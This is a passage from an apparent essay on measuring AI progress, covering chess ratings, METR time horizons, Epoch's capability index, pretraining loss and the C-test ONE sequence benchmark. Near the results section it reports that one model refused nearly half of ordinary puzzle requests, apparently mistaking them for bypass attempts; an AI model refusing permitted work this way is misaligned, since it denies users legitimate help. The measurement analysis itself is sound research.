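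Chess strength is such a metric, at least for one game. Ten times the computing power multiplies strength by about four, so strength grows roughly as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.6. This growth is less than proportional, but if computing power doubles every two years, strength still grows exponentially, by about 52 per cent over each two-year period. Thorstad's inference therefore works for a logarithmic relationship but not for every relationship with diminishing returns.

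Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale. Suppose we compare engines by two-game matches and ignore draws. The odds that one engine wins both games rather than losing both are the square of its odds in a single game. Ten times the computing power then multiplies these odds by about 16, which is more than proportional.

Thorstad also argues from hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. But a large multiple is not absurd if it has a definite meaning. By the chess figures, 33 million times the computing power would add about 1,800 rating points and multiply strength by about 35,000. This means that the stronger program would be expected to score 35,000 points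 for each point its opponent scored, not that it would be 35,000 times as intelligent.

Such a multiple does little to support the argument for an intelligence explosion, though. Thorstad also asks advocates to justify the proportionality thesis for whatever notion of intelligence they choose, and converting chess ratings into odds cannot justify it.

The other fields give Thorstad's argument mixed support. For the oil company BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of drilling. Three such rises in a row would take the rate above 100 per cent, so this metric could never show exponential growth for long. Ten times the computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. This result is more telling because the practical value of a degree doesn't depend on the scale researchers choose for intelligence.

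Part of the argument holds on any scale. If the historical pattern continues, each new chess program needs ten times as much computing power to beat the last by four to one, so five such steps take 100,000 times as much. If machines could improve their successors only by adding hardware, they would soon need enormous amounts of computing power, whether we called their progress linear or exponential. Better software could reduce that need, and the 1994 computer suggests that the reduction might be large.

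### Draws and perfect play

Chess has a perfect strategy, as Hutter's example assumed, and most experts expect a game between two perfect players to end in a draw. Strong engines already draw most of their games against one another. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358.

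Stockfish scored 64 per cent in these games, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points and odds of 1.8 to 1. But it won 6.6 games for every one it lost, which gives a lead of 327 points if we leave out the draws. Similarly, the Stockfish 19 announcement (Stockfish, 2026) reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, which corresponds to odds of only 1.3 to 1, yet the new version won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

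Near perfect play, the rating gap between two players depends heavily on whether draws are counted. Suppose an engine loses one game in a thousand to a perfect player and draws the rest. If a draw counts as half a point, the perfect player scores 50.05 per cent, which puts it about a third of a rating point ahead. If only wins and losses count, its lead is infinite, because it never loses.

In a forum thread called *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, one contributor favours counting only wins and losses, partly because the same improvement to an engine adds fewer ordinary rating points in slow games than in fast ones. Engines with more time to think make fewer mistakes and draw more often. The contributor also suggests starting games from positions where one side is close to winning, which produces fewer draws but changes which skills the test measures.

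A perfect player might not have the highest rating. A program that chose at random among all moves that preserve a draw would never lose from the starting position, but it would often draw against weak opponents. An engine that made occasional mistakes but set difficult problems could score better against those opponents. The rating therefore depends partly on skill at exploiting other players' errors, which can differ from closeness to perfect play.

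### What a rating leaves out

If every player in a closed pool improved by the same amount, nobody's rating would change. ChessBase notes that Carlsen's rating is at its lowest since November 2010, after he lost almost 20 points at an event in Budapest. The rating alone can't show whether he plays worse than he did in 2010 or his rivals play better. EngEngine ratings have the same problem. *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (De Billoëz, 2025) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs fell after stronger ones joined the list. Unlike with human players, testers can at least run an old program again and play it against a new one.

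A rating also applies only to a program running on particular hardware with a particular amount of time. CCRL's rating for Stockfish 17.1 is for eight processors and two minutes per game plus one second per move. Doubling the speed of every engine would produce more draws but otherwise change most of the rating gaps very little, so Elo ratings might not show a speed explosion that all the engines shared.

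The largest limitation of chess ratings is that they cover only chess. One could rate machines on other contests, but an overall rating would require deciding how much each contest counts, and many important tasks have no rules that determine a winner. Some tasks also take too long to repeat often enough, whereas chess engines can play 30 games in an afternoon. Suppose two machines compete once a year to develop the better cancer drug, and one wins 30 years in a row. A machine with odds of 10 to 1 of winning each year would do that about 6 per cent of the time, so the results would not clearly distinguish it from one with odds of 100 to 1.

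## Time horizons, combined benchmark scores and prediction loss

Outside games, researchers need other measures of AI progress. One is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Another is a single score that combines the results of many tests. A third is how well a model predicts text, on which OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026. None of these measures requires a definition of intelligence, and people have used all of them as evidence that progress is accelerating.

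### Tasks measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempt each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

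p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent's 80 per cent horizon is two hours.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of a given length can still have very different success rates on individual tasks of about that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

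METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses later METR figures of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, the longest of which take 16 hours according to Ord. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in January's version took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

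In November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A computer could check success on all the older tasks, so a long time horizon on them is weak evidence of how well models do open-ended work like this.

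Hours have a true zero, so a 12-hour horizon is twice a six-hour one, but it doesn't follow that the agent is twice as capable. Lewis points out that Opus 4.6 gained 426 minutes over Opus 4.5, which had 293. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, which would make the logarithm of the horizon a more natural scale. This logarithm rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with the horizon doubling about every six percentage points. Exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in the number of tasks solved can therefore describe the same progress, as odds and ratings do in chess.

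The choice of people affects the length of the horizons more than the trend. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks from METR's codebase. If they were ten times as fast on every task, using their times instead would divide every horizon by ten but leave the doubling time unchanged.

Changing the mix of tasks affects the estimated doubling time. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

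Because of how the curve is fitted, an agent's score can fall when the agent improves. Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, and its horizon fell by about 25 per cent. Failures on short tasks make the best-fitting curve flatter, and a flatter curve can cross the 50 per cent line later. Lewis uses a related effect to explain why horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024. Around then, the best models finished most of the shortest tasks and moved on to longer ones, which are like chains of short tasks. A small gain in reliability compounds along the chain, so steady improvement in the models could look like a sudden acceleration.

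An acceleration in time horizons is more convincing if it appears on a fixed set of tasks and at all task lengths. It would then show that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was growing faster than before. To show the same for designing better AI systems, METR would need tasks that represent that work, including the parts a computer cannot grade.

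Far above the human level, human completion time stops working as a unit of measurement. Lewis asks how long the average physicist of 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If most would never have discovered it, the task has no length, and an agent that could do it gets no credit on this scale. Experts can estimate the length of a task that would take a colleague a month, but nobody has the experience to distinguish a task of a thousand years from one of ten thousand.

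### Singularities that belong to the scale

Ord compares the time horizon with a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures, which is the average time a system runs before it fails. Both can become infinite after a finite improvement in reliability. For example, if an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by one percentage point a month, its time horizon becomes infinite when that rate reaches 100%.

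| Month | Success on one-hour tasks | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The time horizon exceeds every finite value by the tenth month, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Meanwhile, reliability rises linearly to 100 per cent. Few real systems are perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical.

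Ord borrows a distinction from physics between coordinate singularities, which result from the choice of coordinates, and essential singularities, which remain in any coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one of each. The singularity at the centre is essential, but physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge, the event horizon, was a coordinate singularity. The singularity in the table likewise results from the choice of scale, as does the one Hutter produced when he rescaled the intelligence of chess programs so that a perfect player scored infinity.

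Any quantity can be rescaled to have a ceiling, so a second scale that stays finite does not prove that a singularity is an artefact of the first. It helps to ask what has happened to the agent by the critical date, and whether it could still improve. The agent in the table has stopped failing at one kind of task, but it could still learn harder tasks or do the same ones with less computing power. In Solomonoff's argument about machines that keep doubling their own speed, however, the machines would have carried out infinitely many operations by the end of the fourth year, so the singularity would not be an artefact of the scale.

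Ord adds that an agent with an infinite time horizon might still be less intelligent than a person, because it might be unable to learn continually or from a few examples, and the tasks don't test these abilities. More generally, a narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. Ord's example is a system with unlimited computing power that has effectively solved every problem in fields where a program can check the answers, but has plateaued in fields where no program can.

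Growth in time horizons still matters, since an agent that never failed at month-long programming tasks would change the software industry. But someone who fits a curve to past horizons and finds that it reaches infinity in, say, 2028 has forecast when agents will become perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses.

### One line for models and tests

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from about 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Few models have taken all of them, so an average score would depend on which ones a model happened to take. The index instead places models and benchmarks on the same line and assumes that

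score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Psychologists use the same method, item response theory, in modern intelligence tests. If α is the same for every benchmark, the formula matches Elo's apart from the units, with the benchmark in the role of the opponent.

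Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks, and that the computer puts the easy one at 0 and the hard one at 3.

| Model | Position | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| C | 2 | 88% | 27% |

If a fourth model scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, the formula places it at 3 and predicts, without needing to test it, that it would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark. The index can therefore compare models that have taken no test in common, as long as other models' results link their tests.

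As with Elo ratings, only the gaps between positions affect the predictions, so the zero is a convention. The unit is also a convention, because multiplying every position by ten and dividing every α by ten would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.55. The newer model is not therefore 6 per cent more capable, since that percentage depends on where the zero is set. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 when Epoch AI first published the index.

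The gaps between scores are less arbitrary than the zero point, but they depend on the assumed curve. In the example, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit and going from 50 to 88 per cent as two. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give different gaps. Lewis argues that without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models. The same gain in points also affects test results differently on different benchmarks. A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on a benchmark with an α of 0.1, and by 7.4 on one with an α of 0.2.

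The index contains no human scores, so it can measure models above the human level, but it needs tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. Suppose that every model scores zero on a new benchmark, and that the best model has an ability of 3. If the benchmark's difficulty is 10 and α is 1, the formula predicts that this model will get one question in 1,100 right. A difficulty of 20 predicts a score even closer to the observed zero, and 30 closer still. The data show that the benchmark is very hard but set no upper limit on its difficulty, as with a chess match in which one player loses every game. Likewise, if a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the data would set no upper limit on its ability. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, but that assumption, rather than the data, then determines how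 large the estimate is.

The combined benchmark index can measure increasingly capable AI systems only as long as people keep writing harder tests, and it cannot show in advance how far an unsolved problem is beyond the abilities of today's models.

Replacing old tests with new ones can also change the measured rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress starting in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis observes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If test makers add tests of the skills that companies are improving, measured progress speeds up even if progress in other skills does not.

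Epoch AI also found no acceleration in an index based on a single test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies had not focused their training on such conditions. But Lewis's explanation also predicts a steady trend on this test, because its problems did not change when the other benchmarks did. The result therefore doesn't help us tell whether the acceleration is real but uneven or was created by the choice of tests.

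*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. A faster rise on the index alone cannot establish this, because more hardware or staff could have the same effect. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the inference.

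### Predicting the next word

Language models are first trained to predict text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes it as a common measure for comparing different companies' models.

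Pachocki describes this training as building a compressor. A good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to the tokens it expects. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's main test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a million tokens would take up about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the third model. Differences and ratios in loss therefore correspond to differences and ratios in compressed file size.

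No person has to take or grade the test, because the text supplies the answers. The test can also measure ability beyond what the text's authors could show at the same speed, as long as the text records the results of work that was hard for them. For example, an engineer may have spent a week finding the cause of a bug before writing a one-line repair. To predict that line with confidence, a model has to find the cause immediately.

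But loss has a floor. No predictor of a fair coin can average a loss below 0.69 per toss, and part of any program is equally arbitrary, such as whether its author called a variable "total" or "sum". Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's data, so it is hard to judge how large an improvement a given fall in loss is. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but 91 per cent if it is 0.69. If we defined a model's skill as 1 divided by its avoidable loss, skill would go to infinity as the loss approached the floor, which is another singularity that comes from the choice of scale.

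The link between loss and ability is empirical. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Average loss can also obscure improvements on the tokens that matter most. If ten of a program's 10,000 tokens decide whether its central algorithm works, a model that raises its probability for each of those ten from 1 to 90 per cent reduces its average loss by only 0.0045, and learning the programmers' punctuation habits might reduce it more.

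Companies also improve models after this first stage of training, and the original model's loss does not reflect those improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this effect for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models built on base models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best such models, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, their capability could keep rising at about half its usual speed while loss stayed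 the same.

### The break in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same data from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines, in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate can't last, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero within five years, and the lowest possible loss is above zero.

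The factor of seven is less certain than the break. The old rate is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the factor considerably. If the old rate had been 0.044 a year, the factor would be 3.5. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the old rate but would not produce a break in 2026. Ord was concerned that OpenAI's measurement method might explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that there is little test data, as OpenAI admits.

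Even if loss did start to fall seven times faster, ability may not have improved faster too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses break from their trend while Epoch AI's index and METR's capability measure do not. This is hard to reconcile with the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, although that estimate covers a single company and starts from an earlier date. METR tentatively suggests that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. Reasoning at length helps a model solve problems but, according to OpenAI, does not reduce its loss. A company could therefore make a model that predicts much better but gains less from long reasoning than its predecessors did, and test scores would rise no faster than before.

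The break could also have happened without AI speeding up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers made the improvements at an ordinary pace, and the loss fell sharply when the company applied them together, on more hardware. The decline should then slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fast decline should last longer, but the figures cover less than a year since the break and fit either account.

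## A test with problems harder than its examiner can solve

Epoch AI's index cannot measure the difficulty of a benchmark that every model fails. C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in 2026, estimates a problem's difficulty before anyone has tried to solve it. Its main examiner is a 14-billion-parameter language model that runs on one modest graphics card. The test includes problems that this model could not solve and that much stronger models mostly fail.

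*Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) explains why comparisons with people stop working above the human level. One program reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990 points, nearly four times the best human score of 266,330. The ratio doesn't measure how much better the program is, because the game's designers chose how many points each action earns. In image recognition, people supply the correct answers, so a machine that is more accurate than they are loses marks wherever they made a mistake. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* proposes that AI systems write questions for one another and earn rewards for questions that reveal differences in the others' abilities. Like chess, this would need no human judge, but it would compare the systems only with each other.

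### Starting from the answer

Anyone with a pocket calculator can multiply 7,919 by 6,841 in a few seconds. Finding the two factors of 54,173,879 takes much longer, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication. An examiner who starts with the factors can therefore set a problem that they could not have solved themselves.

Sequence puzzles have the same structure. Following a rule to produce a sequence is usually easy, but working out the rule from the sequence can be very hard. Such tasks, which computer scientists call inverse problems, are common in science. Astronomers, for example, have to infer orbits from the way points of light move across the sky. Many functions seem to be easy to compute but hard to reverse in the strict sense that cryptographers need, though nobody has proved that any function is.

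An examiner can know the answer to a problem without knowing how hard it is to solve. A computer can check a proof of a theorem, but until someone finds a proof, nobody knows how much work finding one will take. C-test ONE estimates that work from the rule behind the sequence, using a quantity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973.

### Levin's Kt

Levin described a search that tries every possible program in rounds. In round k, a program that is ℓ bits long gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. Suppose a 20-bit program produces the right sequence after 1,024 (2^10) steps. It gets enough time in round 30, and by then the search has used about two billion steps, not counting the time spent checking outputs. If a 25-bit program produces the same sequence in only four steps, the search finds that one first, in round 27.

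Levin's Kt is, apart from rounding, the number of the round in which the search succeeds:

Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)].

The minimum is over all programs p that produce the sequence x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and τ(p) is its running time in steps. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the work of the search. The search requires no insight, so Kt sets an upper limit on the effort a problem requires, up to a constant factor, though a solver who recognises the pattern may need far less.

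Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, Kt is computable, but it still depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes Kt by at most a constant only if each machine can simulate the other in at most a fixed multiple of the original running time.

### The C-test of 1998

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the original C-test in 1998. A computer ran through short programs in a minimal programming language, and the letter sequences they produced became puzzles like those in IQ tests. Test-takers had to continue each sequence, and its Kt served as the measure of its difficulty.

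The C-test excludes sequences with two reasonable continuations. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" continues with c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, and with d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. Neither rule is much simpler than the other. Legg and Hutter note that excluding such cases makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test.

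*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that in preliminary experiments, people's success fell as Kt rose and was very low at difficulties of 8 and above. Their scores also correlated with their IQ. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, the C-test can weight all difficulty levels equally or give harder levels more weight.

He also distinguishes the complexity of a task from the complexity of its solution. A game might have a hundred pages of rules, yet a player could win by pressing the same button every time. In a sequence puzzle the two are the same, because the solver has to find the rule that generates the sequence.

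The original reference machine contained no knowledge of the world, so difficulty estimates based on it were too high for anything people know by heart. For example, it would have treated the initials of the months (J, F, M, A, M, J and so on) as an arbitrary string, although most children could continue them.

### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE replaces the programming language with English and the simple computer with a language model. The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, which anyone can download. A program is a phrase such as "the kings and queens of England", and its running time is the number of tokens the model generates while working out the answer.

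C-test ONE measures the length of such a program by the model's prediction loss on the phrase, in bits. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The number of words would be a poor measure because some words are much easier to guess than others.

The model reads the opening of the sequence before it assigns these probabilities, so a phrase that the opening already makes likely adds little to the difficulty. The phrase can be a hint that supplies only what the model could not work out from the opening, rather than the whole rule. The difficulty of a sequence is the negative log probability of the most probable hint that works, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the model can continue without a hint, as it can with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, only the number of tokens counts.

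### One sequence from start to finish

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the puzzles. In one case, Hernández-Orallo's program prompted it for a sequence that combined three remembered lists, on the theme of Michelin stars. The resulting sequence alternates between star levels, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins with 1 star, sweet, Monday, then 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, then 3 stars, salty, Wednesday.

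The same model followed the rule again without seeing the first result, as a check that the rule was clear. It reproduced all 70 terms, so the sequence was valid.

The next step was to look for rival rules that fit the opening but continue the sequence differently. The shortest statement of the intended rule was 131.5 bits long. A rival disqualifies an opening if it is at most 20.6 bits longer than that, the length of the shortest phrase for adding an exception to a rule. After five terms, a rule that repeated those five was 138.9 bits long, so the opening was too short. After 13 terms, the shortest rival anyone had tried was 165.0 bits long, above the limit of 152.1.

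Qwen3-14B then had to continue the sequence from those 13 terms, with various hints.

| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | Failed |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | 3,723 | Failed |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | 1,184 | Succeeded |

The 13 terms include only four tastes, and in its first two attempts the model went back to "sweet" after the fourth. Given the number 5, it looked for another taste, umami. The logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the difficulty of the sequence is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls a sequence "certified" when the reference machine can continue it from at least one description of this kind.

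Finally, twelve other models each made three attempts to give the next five terms after the 13. Of the 36 attempts, 14 were correct. The most common mistake was the one Qwen3-14B had made.

This mistake may be reasonable. The opening stops just before umami, so a person taught that there are four tastes would also answer "sweet". The pipeline tried a four-taste rival that was too long to count, but a shorter wording of the same idea might fall within the 20.6-bit margin. Showing one more term would have removed the ambiguity.

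### Results

The pipeline produced 151 sequences. Of these, 107 were valid, 71 had no acceptable rival when Qwen3-14B assigned the costs, and 51 were certified. The twelve models tested ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, much smaller than the examiner, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their success fell steadily as difficulty rose.

| Difficulty in bits | Sequences | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
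|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with an interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that models always did worse on the harder of two sequences. The result is good evidence that the difficulty estimates work, since the examiner made them without using the models' answers. It is weaker evidence for Kt in particular, because the size of the hint without the running time gave −0.78, and the number of characters in the original rule gave −0.68. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in longer tasks, but even a million tokens add only 20 bits to the difficulty.

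As with METR's time horizon, a model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is one half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, this is about 160 bits. Its fitted success rate falls below one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest certified sequence has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the "supra-intelligence window" for this model.

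One sequence in that range, at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The rule produces the fourth number by multiplying 4 by the brown ball's value of 4, squaring the result to get 256, summing its digits to get 13, adding 4 to get 17, and reversing the digits to get 71. If the result is even, the rule also halves it. No model got the sequence right in 36 attempts, although nearly all of them continued the colours correctly. Qwen3-14B could not find the rule either, but it produced the right terms when given the rule in full. A weaker model therefore set and checked a problem that stronger ones failed to solve, as measuring from below requires.

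GPT-5.6 Sol can solve some problems in the upper range. It was correct in 27 per cent of its attempts there, and it solved two of the ten sequences in most of its attempts at each. With so few sequences, the interval for the share it can solve runs from 3 to 56 per cent, so the position of the upper range is quite uncertain.

Refusals also affect the comparison between models. Claude Fable 5.1 at first refused 100 of 213 requests, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the odd-looking sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo then used a version that passed refused requests to another model, so the published score for Fable 5.1 partly reflects the other model's answers.

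### Is ability in bits on a ratio scale?

Bits have a true zero, and Hernández-Orallo argues that they put ability on a ratio scale. A difficulty of zero would mean the reference machine needed no hint and practically no time. If he is right, changing the reference machine should only multiply every model's ability by the same number, as switching from inches to centimetres does with lengths.

He repeated the analysis with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B, which is smaller, and Phi-4-reasoning, which comes from a different family. The three sets of abilities correlated at 0.985 or higher. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needed more bits to describe the same sequences. The best-fitting lines relating abilities under different machines had intercepts within 7 bits of zero, which is within the margin of error.

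The ratios between individual models vary more than these correlations suggest. The published curves imply the following abilities in bits.

| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 | 77 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 239 | 125 | 1.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 | 98 | 1.5 |

The small number of sequences may explain some of this variation. The ratio is steadier for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, at between 1.8 and 2.0.

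Even a perfect result would not prove that "twice the ability" has a fixed meaning. Suppose that every ability under one machine is exactly 1.46 times the ability under another. If we square all the abilities, they stay proportional, with a factor of about 2.13, but a model that was twice as able as another becomes four times as able. The check cannot distinguish bits from squared bits, so the reason to prefer bits has to come from what they count.

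Hernández-Orallo's reason is that each extra bit doubles the work of a search that tries hints from most to least likely according to the reference machine. But the tested models do not solve the sequences that way. GPT-5.6 Sol could use at most 16,000 tokens per attempt, or about 2^14, and a search of that length would rarely get beyond 14 bits. It solved about half the sequences at 160 bits because it made much better guesses than the reference machine. A gain of 10 bits would therefore show that a model could supply 10 more bits of the hints Qwen3-14B needed, not that it had searched a thousand times as much.

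The choice of machine also changes the difficulty of some sequences more than others. One sequence consists of the names of the months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only a three-word hint and the other two needed the whole rule. Yet the three machines rank the twelve models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 or higher. This is reassuring after Leike and Hutter's results about absurd reference machines, although three language models trained on human text are far from a random selection of machines.

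### What a weaker examiner can miss

Every difficulty estimate in the test is an upper bound, because the pipeline tries only a limited number of hints and another hint might give a lower figure. For the months sequence, the error is probably a bit or two. It can be much larger when the reference machine lacks knowledge that the hint then has to include. This seems to have happened with two of the ten sequences rated above 190 bits. Their rules list things like chess pieces and the materials of the three little pigs' houses, and the six strongest models got them right in 61 and 78 per cent of attempts. A model that solves a sequence rated at 240 bits may therefore have solved a much easier problem than the rating suggests.

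A second reference machine could expose such errors, but only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten. The other two certified nothing above 190 bits. The scale has no maximum, but the method's reach is limited for now because the examiner must at least be able to follow the rule when given it. Hernández-Orallo suggests a series of increasingly capable reference machines, each covering a higher range.

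A sequence can also be harder to solve than its Kt suggests. A rule that applies a cryptographic function to the counting numbers might take one line to state, and its Kt would be low, but its output would look random. The opening terms would give a solver no clues, so it would have to search blindly. C-test ONE avoids most such sequences by accident, because Qwen3-14B cannot carry out cryptographic functions.

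An examiner can also overlook a better answer than its own. One sequence began with the numbered words of "Mary had a little lamb". The intended rule repeated those five words, but the models sensibly continued the rhyme and were marked wrong. Hernández-Orallo found three such faults among the 51 sequences, and removing them strengthens the correlation between difficulty and success to −0.84. He found them partly because the models agreed on the same "wrong" continuation. But if a machine far more capable than the others found a simpler rule that none of them had noticed, its answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

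### Sequences and other abilities

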